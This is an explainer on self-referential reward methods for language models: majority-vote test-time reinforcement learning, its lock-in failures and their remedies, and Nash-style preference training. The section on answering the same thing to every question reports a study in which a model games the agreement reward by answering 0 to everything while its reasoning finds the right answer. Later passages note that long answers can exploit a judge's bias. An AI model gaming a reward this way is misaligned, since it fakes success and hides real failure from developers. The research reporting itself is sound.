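Whereas a diversity reward favours rare answers, a majority-vote reward favours common ones. Developers use majority votes to train on questions without an answer key, in the hope that a model's most common answer is usually right. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known version, called test-time reinforcement learning:

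1. The model writes 64 answers to a question.
2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. An answer that matches the label earns 1, and any other answer earns 0.
4. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the answers.

"Test-time" means the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing the solutions. The table shows accuracy on one attempt, before and after training.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
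|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 hard competition problems) | 12.9% → 40.2% | 4.6% → 10.0% |
| AMC (easier competition problems) | 35.6% → 68.1% | 23.3% → 32.3% |
| MATH-500 (500 maths problems of mixed difficulty) | 46.7% → 83.4% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 29.1% → 27.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

On MATH-500, the Qwen model did almost as well as when it trained on the same questions with the real answers. Training on one test also raised its scores on others, so it had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

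Part of the gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers within the token limit. A 1.5B model initially solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged about 2,300 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. Training shortened those answers to about 620 tokens and raised their accuracy to 71.2%. Accuracy on the hardest problems rose less, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

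### Why 50% is a tipping point

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the right one with probability p. It samples three answers. A right answer matches the majority unless the other two are both wrong, so it earns 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p² on average. A wrong answer matches unless the other two are both right, so it earns 1 − p². The right answer's expected advantage is

(2p − p²) − (1 − p²) = 2p − 1

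At p = 0.4, a right answer earns 0.64 on average and a wrong one earns 0.84, so training favours the wrong answer by 0.2. Under the replicator equation, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This rate is zero at p = 0, 0.5 and 1. It is positive just above 0.5 and negative just below, so small deviations from 0.5 grow and that balance is unstable. Small deviations from 0 and 1 shrink, so "always wrong" and "always right" are both stable. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes only the speed, because three samples that disagree always split two to one.

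Using the full gradient would not help, because it is the same as the frozen-reward gradient. The model's average reward is 1 − p(1 − p), whose slope is also 2p − 1. Training does maximise agreement, but a model that is always wrong agrees with itself as much as one that is always right. If p starts at 0.4, the average reward rises from 0.76 to 1 while accuracy falls from 40% to 0, so the reward curve alone cannot distinguish this failure from success.

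*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in majority voting. The vote can miss the model's most probable answer by chance, or the most probable answer can itself be wrong. Taking more samples reduces only the first kind of error. If the most probable answer is wrong, a larger vote selects it more often. For example, when there are two possible answers and each sample has a 40% chance of being correct, the majority is wrong 65% of the time with 3 samples and about 95% of the time with 65.

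When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes if the rest are split among several wrong answers. It still loses if any one wrong answer gets more votes.

Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can raise its average accuracy while leaving it unable to solve some questions it could solve before. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on seven questions and 40% of the time on three others, each with two possible answers. Its average accuracy is 61%. If training makes it always give its more common answer to each question, accuracy rises to 70%, but it never gets the last three right. Before training, 16 attempts at any one of those three would almost always have included at least one correct answer.

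*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in Qwen3-4B trained on AIME 2024 with majority votes. Accuracy on one attempt rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 32.4% to 16.7%. The two final figures are equal because the trained model solved 5 of the 30 problems on every attempt and never solved the other 25.

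### How one answer locks in

When two answers are almost equally common, chance can still decide which one wins, because each update depends on a small sample. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate how often the answer that starts in second place wins. In their model, if the most common answer makes up a share f of the samples, its logit rises in proportion to f(1 − f), and every other answer's logit falls in proportion to f times its own share. With eight samples split 4, 3 and 1, the logits change by +0.25η, −0.19η and −0.06η, where η is the step size.

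Each update adds some noise to the gap between the two leading answers, but the gap also tends to widen by itself, so early noise matters most. For three samples and two answers, their formula gives

P(runner-up wins) = 1 − Φ( 1.5 × initial gap / √η )

where the gap is the difference between the two logits and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula is exact only in the limit of small steps. If the right answer starts behind, its chances are roughly as follows:

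| Right answer's initial probability | Chance it wins, η = 0.1 | Chance it wins, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 35% | 11% |
| 45% | 17% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 3% | practically zero |

Smaller steps make the result more predictable but not more accurate. They remove the luck that a right answer needs when it starts behind.

In a neural network the answers share parameters, so lowering the logit of one answer also moves the others. When Hwang and colleagues ignored this effect, their forecasts would have needed a step size 12 to 40 times larger to fit the results. So before training, they measured how much changing one answer's logit moved the others, and included these measurements in a simulation.

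They tested it on three models of up to 7B parameters, using 500 ten-option multiple-choice questions per model. An answer won when its probability reached 95%. For the smaller Qwen model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions. The simulation forecast the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes. In runs on single questions, its mean squared error was 0.057 to 0.084 lower.

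In the runs that continued for 300 steps, the winning answer never changed on any of the 1,792 questions that had one. This is strong evidence of lock-in, but the experiment used single-letter answers, not long chains of reasoning, and the training included no KL penalty.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that reason at length and tracked each maths problem separately. Across three models, 21.6% of problems got worse and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The 0.7% excludes problems that a model already solved sometimes and learned to solve reliably. Those problems account for most of the gain in average accuracy.

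The share of MATH-500 problems that got worse varied widely by model, from 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B to 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Most of Qwen3-4B's votes were right from the start. Llama's average accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the losses.

Lin and colleagues use the term "correct-answer extinction window" for the early period of training when a right answer can still survive. Among the MATH-500 problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the right answer won about 58% of the early votes but almost none in the last third of training. A developer can watch for this loss without an answer key by tracking the flip rate, the share of problems whose majority answer has changed since the previous step. The right answer made up 41.1% of Llama's samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3%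 after it fell. A falling flip rate is only a warning, because votes also stop changing when a model settles on the right answer.

### The same answer to every question

Lock-in happens on individual questions, but a model can also move towards giving the same answer to all of them. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,024 questions, taking a vote among 16 answers to each and updating on 8 of those answers. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, but its performance collapsed after 500 steps, and by step 846 it was answering 0 to every question.

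In two examples from the paper, one about a sugar solution and the other about a moment of inertia, the right answer appears in the model's reasoning (68.4 grams and τ₀/k), but the model gives 0 as its final answer. Every sample gave the same final answer, so each earned the full reward of 1.

A model can easily win every vote by always answering 0. If it tries to solve the problem instead, it needs the skill to reach the same answer in all 16 attempts, and a small mistake in any of them lowers its reward. Writing 0 requires no calculation. The KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, was far too weak to prevent this. In the two-answer example, a model that starts at 50% stays there only if the coefficient is above 0.5.

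Of the smaller models that Rahman and colleagues studied, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra maths training, benefited from training on majority votes. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at maths while its training reward rose. Zuo and colleagues had reported that the same model improved from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500, but they trained it on the test questions themselves, while Rahman and colleagues tested on new questions.

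Whether a model learns from majority votes also depends on its earlier training. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B did learn from them after Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned it on 43,500 maths problems with full reasoning. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning didn't work. Further pretraining on maths texts increased the benefit, but only when combined with the reasoning examples.

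### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that training in the original experiments made the model more accurate than its own earlier majority votes. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right on 66.4% of MATH-500 problems. After training, its single answers were right more often than that. Training must therefore have done more than make the model give each question's original majority answer more often, since that could not have raised accuracy above 66.4%.

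Zuo and colleagues attribute this partly to "lucky hits". At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's mistakes were so varied that, even when the majority answer was wrong, most wrong answers didn't match it and correctly earned a reward of 0.

This figure makes the method look better than it is. Suppose all 32 answers to a question are wrong and 5 of them share the most common mistake. The majority vote rewards those 5 and correctly gives the other 27 a reward of 0, so 27 of the 32 rewards are correct, but the model is trained to make the common mistake more often. With an answer key, all 32 would earn 0 and GRPO would learn nothing from the question.

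Wilson and colleagues offer a better explanation, based on the whole batch of questions. Each update changes parameters that all questions share. If right answers to different questions need similar skills, their contributions to the update point in a common direction, and their total grows in proportion to the number of questions. Errors that point in unrelated directions partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that number. Quadrupling the number of questions therefore halves these errors relative to the useful contributions. A larger batch doesn't reduce the relative size of an error that all questions share, because that error grows as fast as the useful contributions.

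To test this, they calculated which way different rewards would push the same model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the same answers. The last column is the cosine between each reward's expected update and the expected update from an answer key, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine with the answer-key update |
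|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Answer key with random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Answer key with errors that reject long right answers and accept short wrong ones | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| The same kind of error, more often | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Majority votes pushed all five models tested in almost exactly the right direction on average, with cosines of 0.997 to 1.013. A question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the full update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

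Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself on some questions can correct its answers to others. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps and tested it on hard problems outside the training set. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these problems. After training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

The comparison leaves out questions on which every sample was right or every sample was wrong, because an answer key gives no training signal there. For Qwen3-4B, this removed 92 of 256 questions. This is an important gap because majority votes can still affect the model on these questions, and when all the samples are wrong, they can only reinforce a mistake.

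Small differences also add up over a run. Before training, the majority answer among 64 was right on 74.7% of MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 77.2% with majority-vote training and 84.5% with an answer key. The errors of successive updates were slightly aligned, so they accumulated a little faster than independent errors would.

The evidence on lock-in and on cancelling errors comes from different conditions. Errors cancel best in short runs on large batches of varied questions, with a model whose mistakes differ from one question to the next. Lock-in is more likely when a weak model trains repeatedly on a few hard questions, as when Zuo and colleagues made 80 training passes over the 30 AIME problems. Hwang and colleagues also found that questions affect one another. The initially leading answer won 83% of the time when the model trained on each question separately, but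 68% when it trained on 64 together.

Interaction between questions does not always help, however. A tendency to answer 0 is the same error on every question, so it doesn't cancel.

### Keeping other answers available

Zhou and colleagues try to keep right answers in the sample even when they are in the minority. Their method, EVOL-RL, gives majority answers a reward between 0.5 and 1 and valid minority answers one between −1 and −0.5. Within each group, answers with more unusual reasoning get higher rewards. The method also adds an entropy bonus and lets rare answers with high rewards gain probability faster.

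EVOL-RL beat plain majority voting by an average of 5.3 percentage points on one attempt and 11.8 points in the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. These averages cover two models, three training sets and five tests. The table shows one of the largest differences, for Qwen3-4B trained on AIME 2024 and tested on AIME 2025.

| Training | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
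|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| Majority vote | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1% | 42.0% |

EVOL-RL never ranks a minority answer above a majority one, so it doesn't directly overturn a wrong vote, but it does preserve alternative answers. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of questions with a wrong majority answer that had at least one correct sample. Between steps 40 and 105 of training on MATH-500, this share fell from 45.1% to 38.3% with plain voting but rose from 45.3% to 55.5% with EVOL-RL.

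The entropy bonus can matter more than the novelty reward. After training on AIME 2024, removing the entropy bonus lowered the 42.0% in the table to 27.8%, while removing the novelty reward lowered it to 37.4%. The same additions helped when training used an answer key, so some of the benefit comes from better exploration in general.

Other methods change how the model counts votes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote reduces dozens of answers to one label and discards all other information about them. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) uses more of this information by treating the samples as a graph. Two samples are connected only if they give the same answer, and the connection is stronger if their reasoning is similar and the model was confident in both. The replicator equation then selects a group of strongly connected samples,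 whose answer becomes the label.

A right minority of n samples can beat a wrong majority of m if

(strength of the minority's connections) / (strength of the majority's connections) > (m − 1)/(n − 1)

When 8 answers are right and 24 are wrong, the connections among the right answers must be 3.3 times as strong as those among the wrong ones for the right answers to win. Similar reasoning alone will rarely make them that strong. But the model also tended to be more confident in right answers, and with the difference in confidence that Mehrish and Vascon measured, the right answers can win even if their reasoning is no more consistent than that of the wrong ones. If the model is more confident in its wrong answers, using confidence makes the result worse.

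Over 42 combinations of model and test, CoRE improved accuracy by 21.7 percentage points on average, compared with 20.4 for plain voting. Plain voting therefore accounts for most of the gain. All seven models did better with CoRE when trained on the second-hardest group of MATH-500 problems, but six of the seven did slightly better with plain voting when trained on the full set. This fits the theory, since CoRE has little to recover when the majority is already right.

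Developers can also give less weight to unreliable votes. Wang and colleagues train on pairs of answers, one that matches the majority answer and one that doesn't. When the vote is close, their method puts more weight on pairs that the model already ranks the same way as the vote, which makes the update more cautious. Across six tests and five models, the method equalled or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 cases. It cannot detect a mistake that most samples share, because it treats a large majority as reliable even when the majority is wrong.

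Lin and colleagues use the flip rate instead. Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces rewards while the majority keeps changing, gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips some updates once a contested question has settled. Compared with plain voting, it raised average accuracy on four maths tests from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. For Llama, the share of problems on which the model got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

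On an isolated question, smaller training steps make the model more likely to settle on the answer it initially favors, so they shouldn't by themselves help a correct answer that starts out less probable. They may help by giving training on other questions time to improve the model before it settles on an answer.

Other proposals restrict which majority answers count or check answers against outside evidence. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses a majority answer as the label only if the agreement is strong enough, and also marks some answers as wrong so that the model can learn to avoid them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an external tool, which can correct a common mistake even when the model is confident in it.

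## What happens when a model is scored against itself or a population?

A majority vote needs final answers that can match exactly, which essays and dinner suggestions rarely have. A judge can still say which of two responses is better, and a developer can reward each response for how often it wins. Let P(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers response y to response y′. The reward for y is its win rate against the model's own output distribution:

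r(y, π) = Σ P(y ≻ y′) π(y′), summed over all responses y′

Some methods use a pool of the model's past versions as the opponent. Whether the model is scored against itself or this pool, a response that wins easily early in training can lose later, once the opponent has changed.

### Three dinners in a cycle

Suppose 40% of annotators rank pasta above curry and curry above soup, 35% rank curry above soup and soup above pasta, and 25% rank soup above pasta and pasta above curry. Each annotator is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, since 65% prefer pasta to curry, 75% prefer curry to soup, and 60% prefer soup to pasta. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses this example of the Condorcet paradox to compare training methods.

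The table shows the rewards for four mixtures of suggestions.

| Model's mix (pasta / curry / soup) | Win rate of pasta | Win rate of curry | Win rate of soup | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 50.5% | 40.5% | 55.5% | 50% |
| 30 / 10 / 60 | 45.5% | 60.5% | 50.5% | 50% |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 57% | 52% | 37% | 50% |
| 50 / 20 / 30 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A model scored against itself always has an average win rate of 50%, because every win for one of its responses is a loss for another, so the score can't show whether training is making progress. Subtracting the constant 50% gives the antisymmetric case, so frozen updates behave as they do in rock-paper-scissors. A model that mostly suggests pasta shifts towards soup, then curry, then pasta again, either circling the balanced mixture in the last row or spiralling away from it.

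### The preference game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) treats training as a game between two policies, where the winner is the one whose response the judge prefers. At the Nash equilibrium, both use a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a policy exists, whatever the preferences are. For the three dinners, this policy is the 50/20/30 mixture.

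Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward to the annotators' choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( r(y′) − r(y) ) )

This puts every response on a single scale of quality. No such scale can rank the dinners, because pasta would have to be above curry, curry above soup, and soup above pasta. The Nash approach instead uses a preference model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one people would choose, so it can represent a cycle.

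Pásztor and colleagues point out that when preferences are cyclic, the fitted reward depends on which pairs the annotators compared. Suppose most people prefer pasta to curry, curry to soup, and soup to pasta. If annotators never compared pasta with soup, pasta gets the highest reward. If they never compared pasta with curry, curry does, and if they never compared curry with soup, soup does. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, curry gets the highest reward because it wins 55% of its comparisons. RLHF without a KL penalty would then always suggest curry, although 65% of people prefer pasta to curry.

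Munos and colleagues add that the equilibrium changes more smoothly than the RLHF policy as the population changes. Suppose the three groups of annotators make up 34%, 33% and 33%, and one percentage point moves from the first group to the second. With equal numbers of comparisons, the RLHF policy switches from always choosing pasta to always choosing curry, while each dish's share at the equilibrium changes by at most two percentage points.

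However, the equilibrium doesn't generally preserve minority tastes. If one response beats every other by 51% to 49%, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to give that response every time. The mixture in the dinner example comes from the cycle, and cycles may be rare in practice. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a judge's preferences among real model outputs were cyclic in only 1.4% of sets of three.

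With a KL penalty of weight β on both players, the equilibrium π\* is unique and satisfies

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( r(y, π\*)/β )

This is the same formula as for a fixed reward, except that the reward is now the win rate against π\* itself.

### Why the last model matters

Many methods for solving games guarantee only that the average of all the policies so far approaches the equilibrium. To deploy that average, a developer would have to store every version of a language model and pick one at random for each request. The latest version alone might be far from the equilibrium and, for example, suggest soup almost every time. Last-iterate convergence means that the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium, so the developer can deploy a single model.

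One way to achieve this is the extragradient method, which Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, adapt to preference games. If θ holds one logit per response, each update works as follows:

1. Measure every response's win rate against the current policy π.
2. Take a trial step to θ′ = (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_ref + η r(·, π), where η is the step size. This raises the logits of winning responses and pulls all logits towards the reference model.
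3. Measure every response's win rate against the trial policy π′.
4. Go back to θ and take the real step, to (1 − ηβ)θ + ηβθ_ref + η r(·, π′).

The trial step helps because it turns the update slightly towards the balanced mixture. Without the KL penalty, and on a suitable scale, a plain update moves a policy close to the mixture at right angles to the line between them. If each step covers a tenth of the distance to the mixture, Pythagoras's theorem gives a new distance of √(1 + 0.1²), or 1.005 times the old one. After 200 steps, the policy is 2.7 times as far away. At the end of a trial step, the next update points slightly inwards. A step in that direction from the original point makes the new distance √(0.99² + 0.1²), or 0.995 times the old one. After 200 such steps, the policy is at 37% of its original distance.

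Zhou and colleagues prove that with the KL penalty and exact win rates, after T updates the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the latest policy is at most (1 − ηβ)ᵀ times its initial value. Random errors in the win rates add a constant to this bound but don't slow the convergence. But η can be at most 1/(β + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. With three dinners and β = 0.1, the bound halves about every 49 updates. With a million possible responses, it halves about every 14 million updates, and a language model can write far more responses than that.

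*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* by Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) introduces Nash Prox, a method that adds a second KL penalty to keep the model close to a slowly updated copy of itself. This penalty makes each stage of the game easier to solve. Because the copy moves with the model, only the original penalty affects where training ends up. Their proof covers networks in which responses share parameters, but under conditions that large language models may not meet.

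### Comparisons with reward-based training

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text. Their best method, Nash-MD, used an opponent that was mostly the current model, with a small contribution from the initial one. The choice of opponent strongly affected the results. A model trained only against the initial model beat that model 94.3% of the time but won only 14.8% of comparisons with an RLHF model.

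The table compares Nash methods with training that assumes a single scale of quality. Online DPO (direct preference optimisation) makes this assumption but works without a separate reward model. RLOO is a reinforcement-learning method similar to GRPO.

| Source | Nash method | Compared with | Nash method's win rate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | Nash-MD | RLHF | 59.8% | PaLM 2 Large |
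| Munos and colleagues | plain self-play | RLHF | 48.9% | PaLM 2 Large |
| Tiapkin and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B | Nash Prox | online DPO | 53.4% | Gemma-3-27B |
| Tiapkin and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B | plain self-play | online DPO | 47.2% | Gemma-3-27B |
| Pásztor and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Nash-MD | RLOO | 60.7% | preference model from training |

Plain self-play did slightly worse than the reward-based methods, and the stabilised versions did better. The 60.7% is the weakest evidence, because the judge was the preference model used to train Nash-MD. Munos and colleagues also warn that their comparison depends on the quality of the reward and preference models, and they don't claim their method is superior. None of these experiments shows that the gains came from handling cycles.

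Zhou and colleagues didn't include a reward-based method. Their best Gemma-2-2B model beat the reference model 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for Nash-MD, again according to the preference model used in training. They also report that one method did worse than Nash-MD against the reference model but beat Nash-MD directly. These results are hard to fit on a single scale of quality, but the three models don't form a cycle, because both methods beat the reference model.

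A randomised policy may be unsuitable where users need consistent answers, so Pásztor and colleagues propose a game in which a leader responds first and a follower sees that response and tries to improve on it. In the dinner example, the leader always suggests pasta, because its worst loss (60% to soup) is smaller than that of any other dish, and the follower then suggests soup. In their experiment, the leader tied with Nash-MD and the follower beat it 59.4% of the time, but this requires generating a second response. When they trained an 8B model, however, the follower's accuracy on an instruction-following test was 61.9%, compared with 71.7% for the leader.

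### The November 2026 study of direct Nash optimisation

Direct Nash optimisation (DNO) also defines the reward as the win rate against the model's own samples. Measuring that win rate properly would take too many comparisons, so developers use a practical version. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, reimplemented it and ran three rounds of the following steps:

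1. The model writes five responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o provides a sixth.
2. GPT-4o gives all six a score from 0 to 6.
3. The program forms pairs in which the better response scores at least 5 and leads by at least two points, or by one point if the model's response beats GPT-4o's.
4. The model trains on these pairs with DPO, along with some pairs from earlier rounds.

They then measured how often each model's responses beat GPT-4o's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge and an adjustment for length.

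| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 37.0% | 7.1% |
| DNO | 45.3% | 18.4% |

Llama 3.1 70B, with almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B model, scored 41.4%. However, GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent, so some of the gain may come from learning to write like GPT-4o. In separate runs, leaving out GPT-4o's responses lowered the 8B model's score from 43.9% to 37.0%, the same as DPO on a fixed dataset. That comparison wasn't controlled, but it suggests the teacher's responses accounted for much of the advantage. The responses also became longer, from about 1,400 to 7,500 characters for Mistral. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration only once.

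The study provides little evidence about Nash equilibria, because GPT-4o gave each response a single score, so the pairs for a prompt could not form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues also did not test the mixture of models from all rounds, to which the theoretical guarantee applies. They showed that repeated training on rated samples can work well, but did not compare it with reinforcement learning from a reward model.

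### From AlphaStar's league to policy-space response oracles

Researchers working on games ran into the problem of cycles earlier. A program that plays only its latest copy can lose the ability to beat older strategies. AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, therefore trained in a league that kept frozen copies of past players. The main agents played themselves and the rest of the league, with more games against opponents that often beat them. Other players, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole.

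Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which researchers introduced in 2017, turn this idea into a general procedure. The program keeps a population of policies, computes the equilibrium of the game in which players can choose only from that population, trains a new policy to beat that equilibrium, and adds it to the population. In the dinner example, three rounds are enough:

| Population | Equilibrium within the population | Best rival's win rate against it | Best rival's win rate against the population's safest mixture |
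|---|---|---|---|
| pasta | always pasta | 60% (soup) | 60% |
| pasta, soup | always soup | 75% (curry) | 55% |
| pasta, soup, curry | 50% pasta, 20% curry, 30% soup | 50% | 50% |

The equilibrium within the population gets worse in the second round, although the population has improved. An even mixture of pasta and soup would lose to its best rival only 55% of the time. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures progress by the population's safest mixture, the one that does best against its strongest rival. The paper proves that PSRO never makes this measure worse and eventually reaches the equilibrium of the full game if the game is finite and each new policy is an exact best response.

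Several later versions of PSRO reward new policies for making the population more diverse. They measure diversity by the range of results that the population and its mixtures can achieve against the current opponents. Yao and colleagues prove that a population that is more diverse in this sense is not necessarily closer to equilibrium, or vice versa. Boone and Piliouras's version of rock-paper-scissors, which adds the move "fork", is an example. Against an opponent who always plays rock, paper wins 1 and fork loses 10, so a population of paper and fork has results from −10 to 1. A population of rock, paper and scissors has results only from −1 to 1, so it is less diverse by this measure. But it contains the equilibrium, while every mixture of paper and fork loses to scissors.

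Their own version rewards a new policy for being different from every mixture of the existing ones. Adding more mixtures can't make the safest mixture worse, but it may not improve it. For example, adding fork to a population that contains only rock creates new mixtures, but all of them are worse than rock.

Other successors train several new policies in parallel or store the whole population in one network. Language-model training mostly accounts for past opponents with methods that need fewer resources. Munos and colleagues tried averaging the parameters of past models, which worked less well than Nash-MD. In DNO, the pairs from earlier rounds serve a similar purpose. When Tsai and colleagues left them out, Llama's win rate against GPT-4o fell from 44.9% to 35.0%.

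### When the judge is wrong

An equilibrium is only as good as the judgements that define the game. If a judge prefers long answers, the equilibrium policy writes long answers, and comparing it with other policies can't expose the problem because the same judge decides every comparison. RLHF has the same problem, since fitting a reward to that judge's choices would not remove the bias.

Ahmed and colleagues focus on cases where small errors reverse a narrow majority. Suppose only 48% of people prefer soup to pasta, but the judge reports 52%. Pasta truly beats both other dishes, so the model should always suggest it. The judge's error creates a cycle, and at the resulting equilibrium the model suggests pasta only 60% of the time. The loss in quality is much smaller than the change in behaviour, because always suggesting pasta would beat this mixture only 51.4% of the time.

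More generally, if the judge is never wrong by more than four points on any pair, no rival can truly beat the equilibrium policy more than 54% of the time. But developers usually know only the average error on typical responses, and the judge may be much less accurate on rare ones. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, analyse this case for a method that samples responses from an existing model and computes the equilibrium among them. With enough samples, the best rival's true win rate is at most

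½ + 1.5 × (judge's typical error) / (probability of the model's rarest response)

If the typical error is one percentage point and the rarest response has a probability of 10%, this allows a rival to win 65% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues also construct cases where no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

Ahmed and colleagues' remedy is to let an adversary alter the judge's preferences within a set limit and to train for the worst case. In small artificial games, this improved the worst-case result on all 60 prompts when the limit matched the size of the possible errors. A policy trained for much larger errors than could occur did worse than one from ordinary Nash training. They also used the method to train a 1.5B model to summarise text and compared it with Nash-MD, using three language models not involved in training as judges. The robust model won 57.7% to 73.2%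 of the time in five of six comparisons and 49.2% in the sixth.

The method can protect against disagreement between judges only if the limit is wide enough to include people's actual preferences. If the training judge and the outside judges all favour long summaries, a model can win every comparison by writing more than readers want.

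## How can the gradient be estimated from samples?

Diversity bonuses, majority votes and win rates all depend on the model's output distribution, but a training program has only a few samples from it. Estimating the reward from those samples can introduce errors even when the judge is perfect, and estimating the gradient can introduce further errors.

### Counting matches

Suppose a model gives 100 different answers equally often, and a developer wants to know how likely two of its outputs are to coincide. The true probability is Σ π(y)², or 0.01. The obvious method is to draw n = 8 samples, work out each answer's share of them, and add up the squared shares:

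Σ (n_y / n)²

Here n_y is the number of samples that give answer y. This estimate averages 0.134. It can never fall below 0.125, because it also compares each sample with itself, so 8 of the 64 comparisons match automatically. Leaving those out removes the bias:

Σ n_y (n_y − 1) / ( n(n − 1) )

This is the share of pairs of separate samples that match. It averages exactly 0.01, but it is noisy. With 8 samples, it is 0 three times out of four and at least 0.036 otherwise.

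The bias is harmless in some uses. On average, the first formula gives 1/8 plus 7/8 of the true probability, so its gradient points in the right direction and is slightly too small. The bias matters when the developer compares the estimate with a target or takes its logarithm. For example, entropy computed from the shares of 8 samples can't exceed log 8 (2.08), while the true entropy here is log 100 (4.61).

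More generally, the average of any function of n samples is a polynomial of degree at most n in the answer probabilities. The match probability has degree 2, so two samples are enough. Entropy is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of samples gives an unbiased estimate from shares alone. GX-Chen and colleagues cite this kind of difficulty as a drawback of objectives that apply a nonlinear function to an expected reward. For complete outputs, averaging −log π(y) over samples avoids the problem, because a language model can compute π(y) for each output it generates. This doesn't work for final answers, because many different texts can express the same answer.

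SetPO, the diversity method of Li and colleagues, leaves out self-comparisons but then takes the logarithm of each average similarity, which leaves a small bias that shrinks as the group grows. For tasks with many steps, the algorithm in *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* updates a running estimate of the occupancy measure after every step instead of starting again with each batch. This reduces noise, but the estimate can lag behind the policy.

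### Scoring a set of samples

A developer can avoid estimating the distribution by scoring several samples together. Let F(y₁, …, yₙ) be any fixed score for a set, and let the objective J be its average. The gradient follows in three steps:

1. The samples are independent, so the probability of the set is π(y₁) × … × π(yₙ), and its logarithm is the sum of the log π(yᵢ).
2. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm.
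3. Therefore ∇J = E[ F(y₁, …, yₙ) × Σ ∇log π(yᵢ) ].

F doesn't change with the policy, so this is the full gradient. In the dinner recommender, frozen updates gave the variety bonus only half its weight. Scoring each pair of suggestions as a whole, by its average reward plus the bonus, gives the bonus its full weight.

The drawback is noise, because every sample gets the credit for the whole set. If the score is the best reward in the set and four answers earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, all four are credited with 0.9. *RSPO* (2025) refers to this as "hitchhiking". The leave-one-out form credits each sample only with what it adds:

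∇J = E[ Σ ( F(all samples) − F(all samples except yᵢ) ) ∇log π(yᵢ) ]

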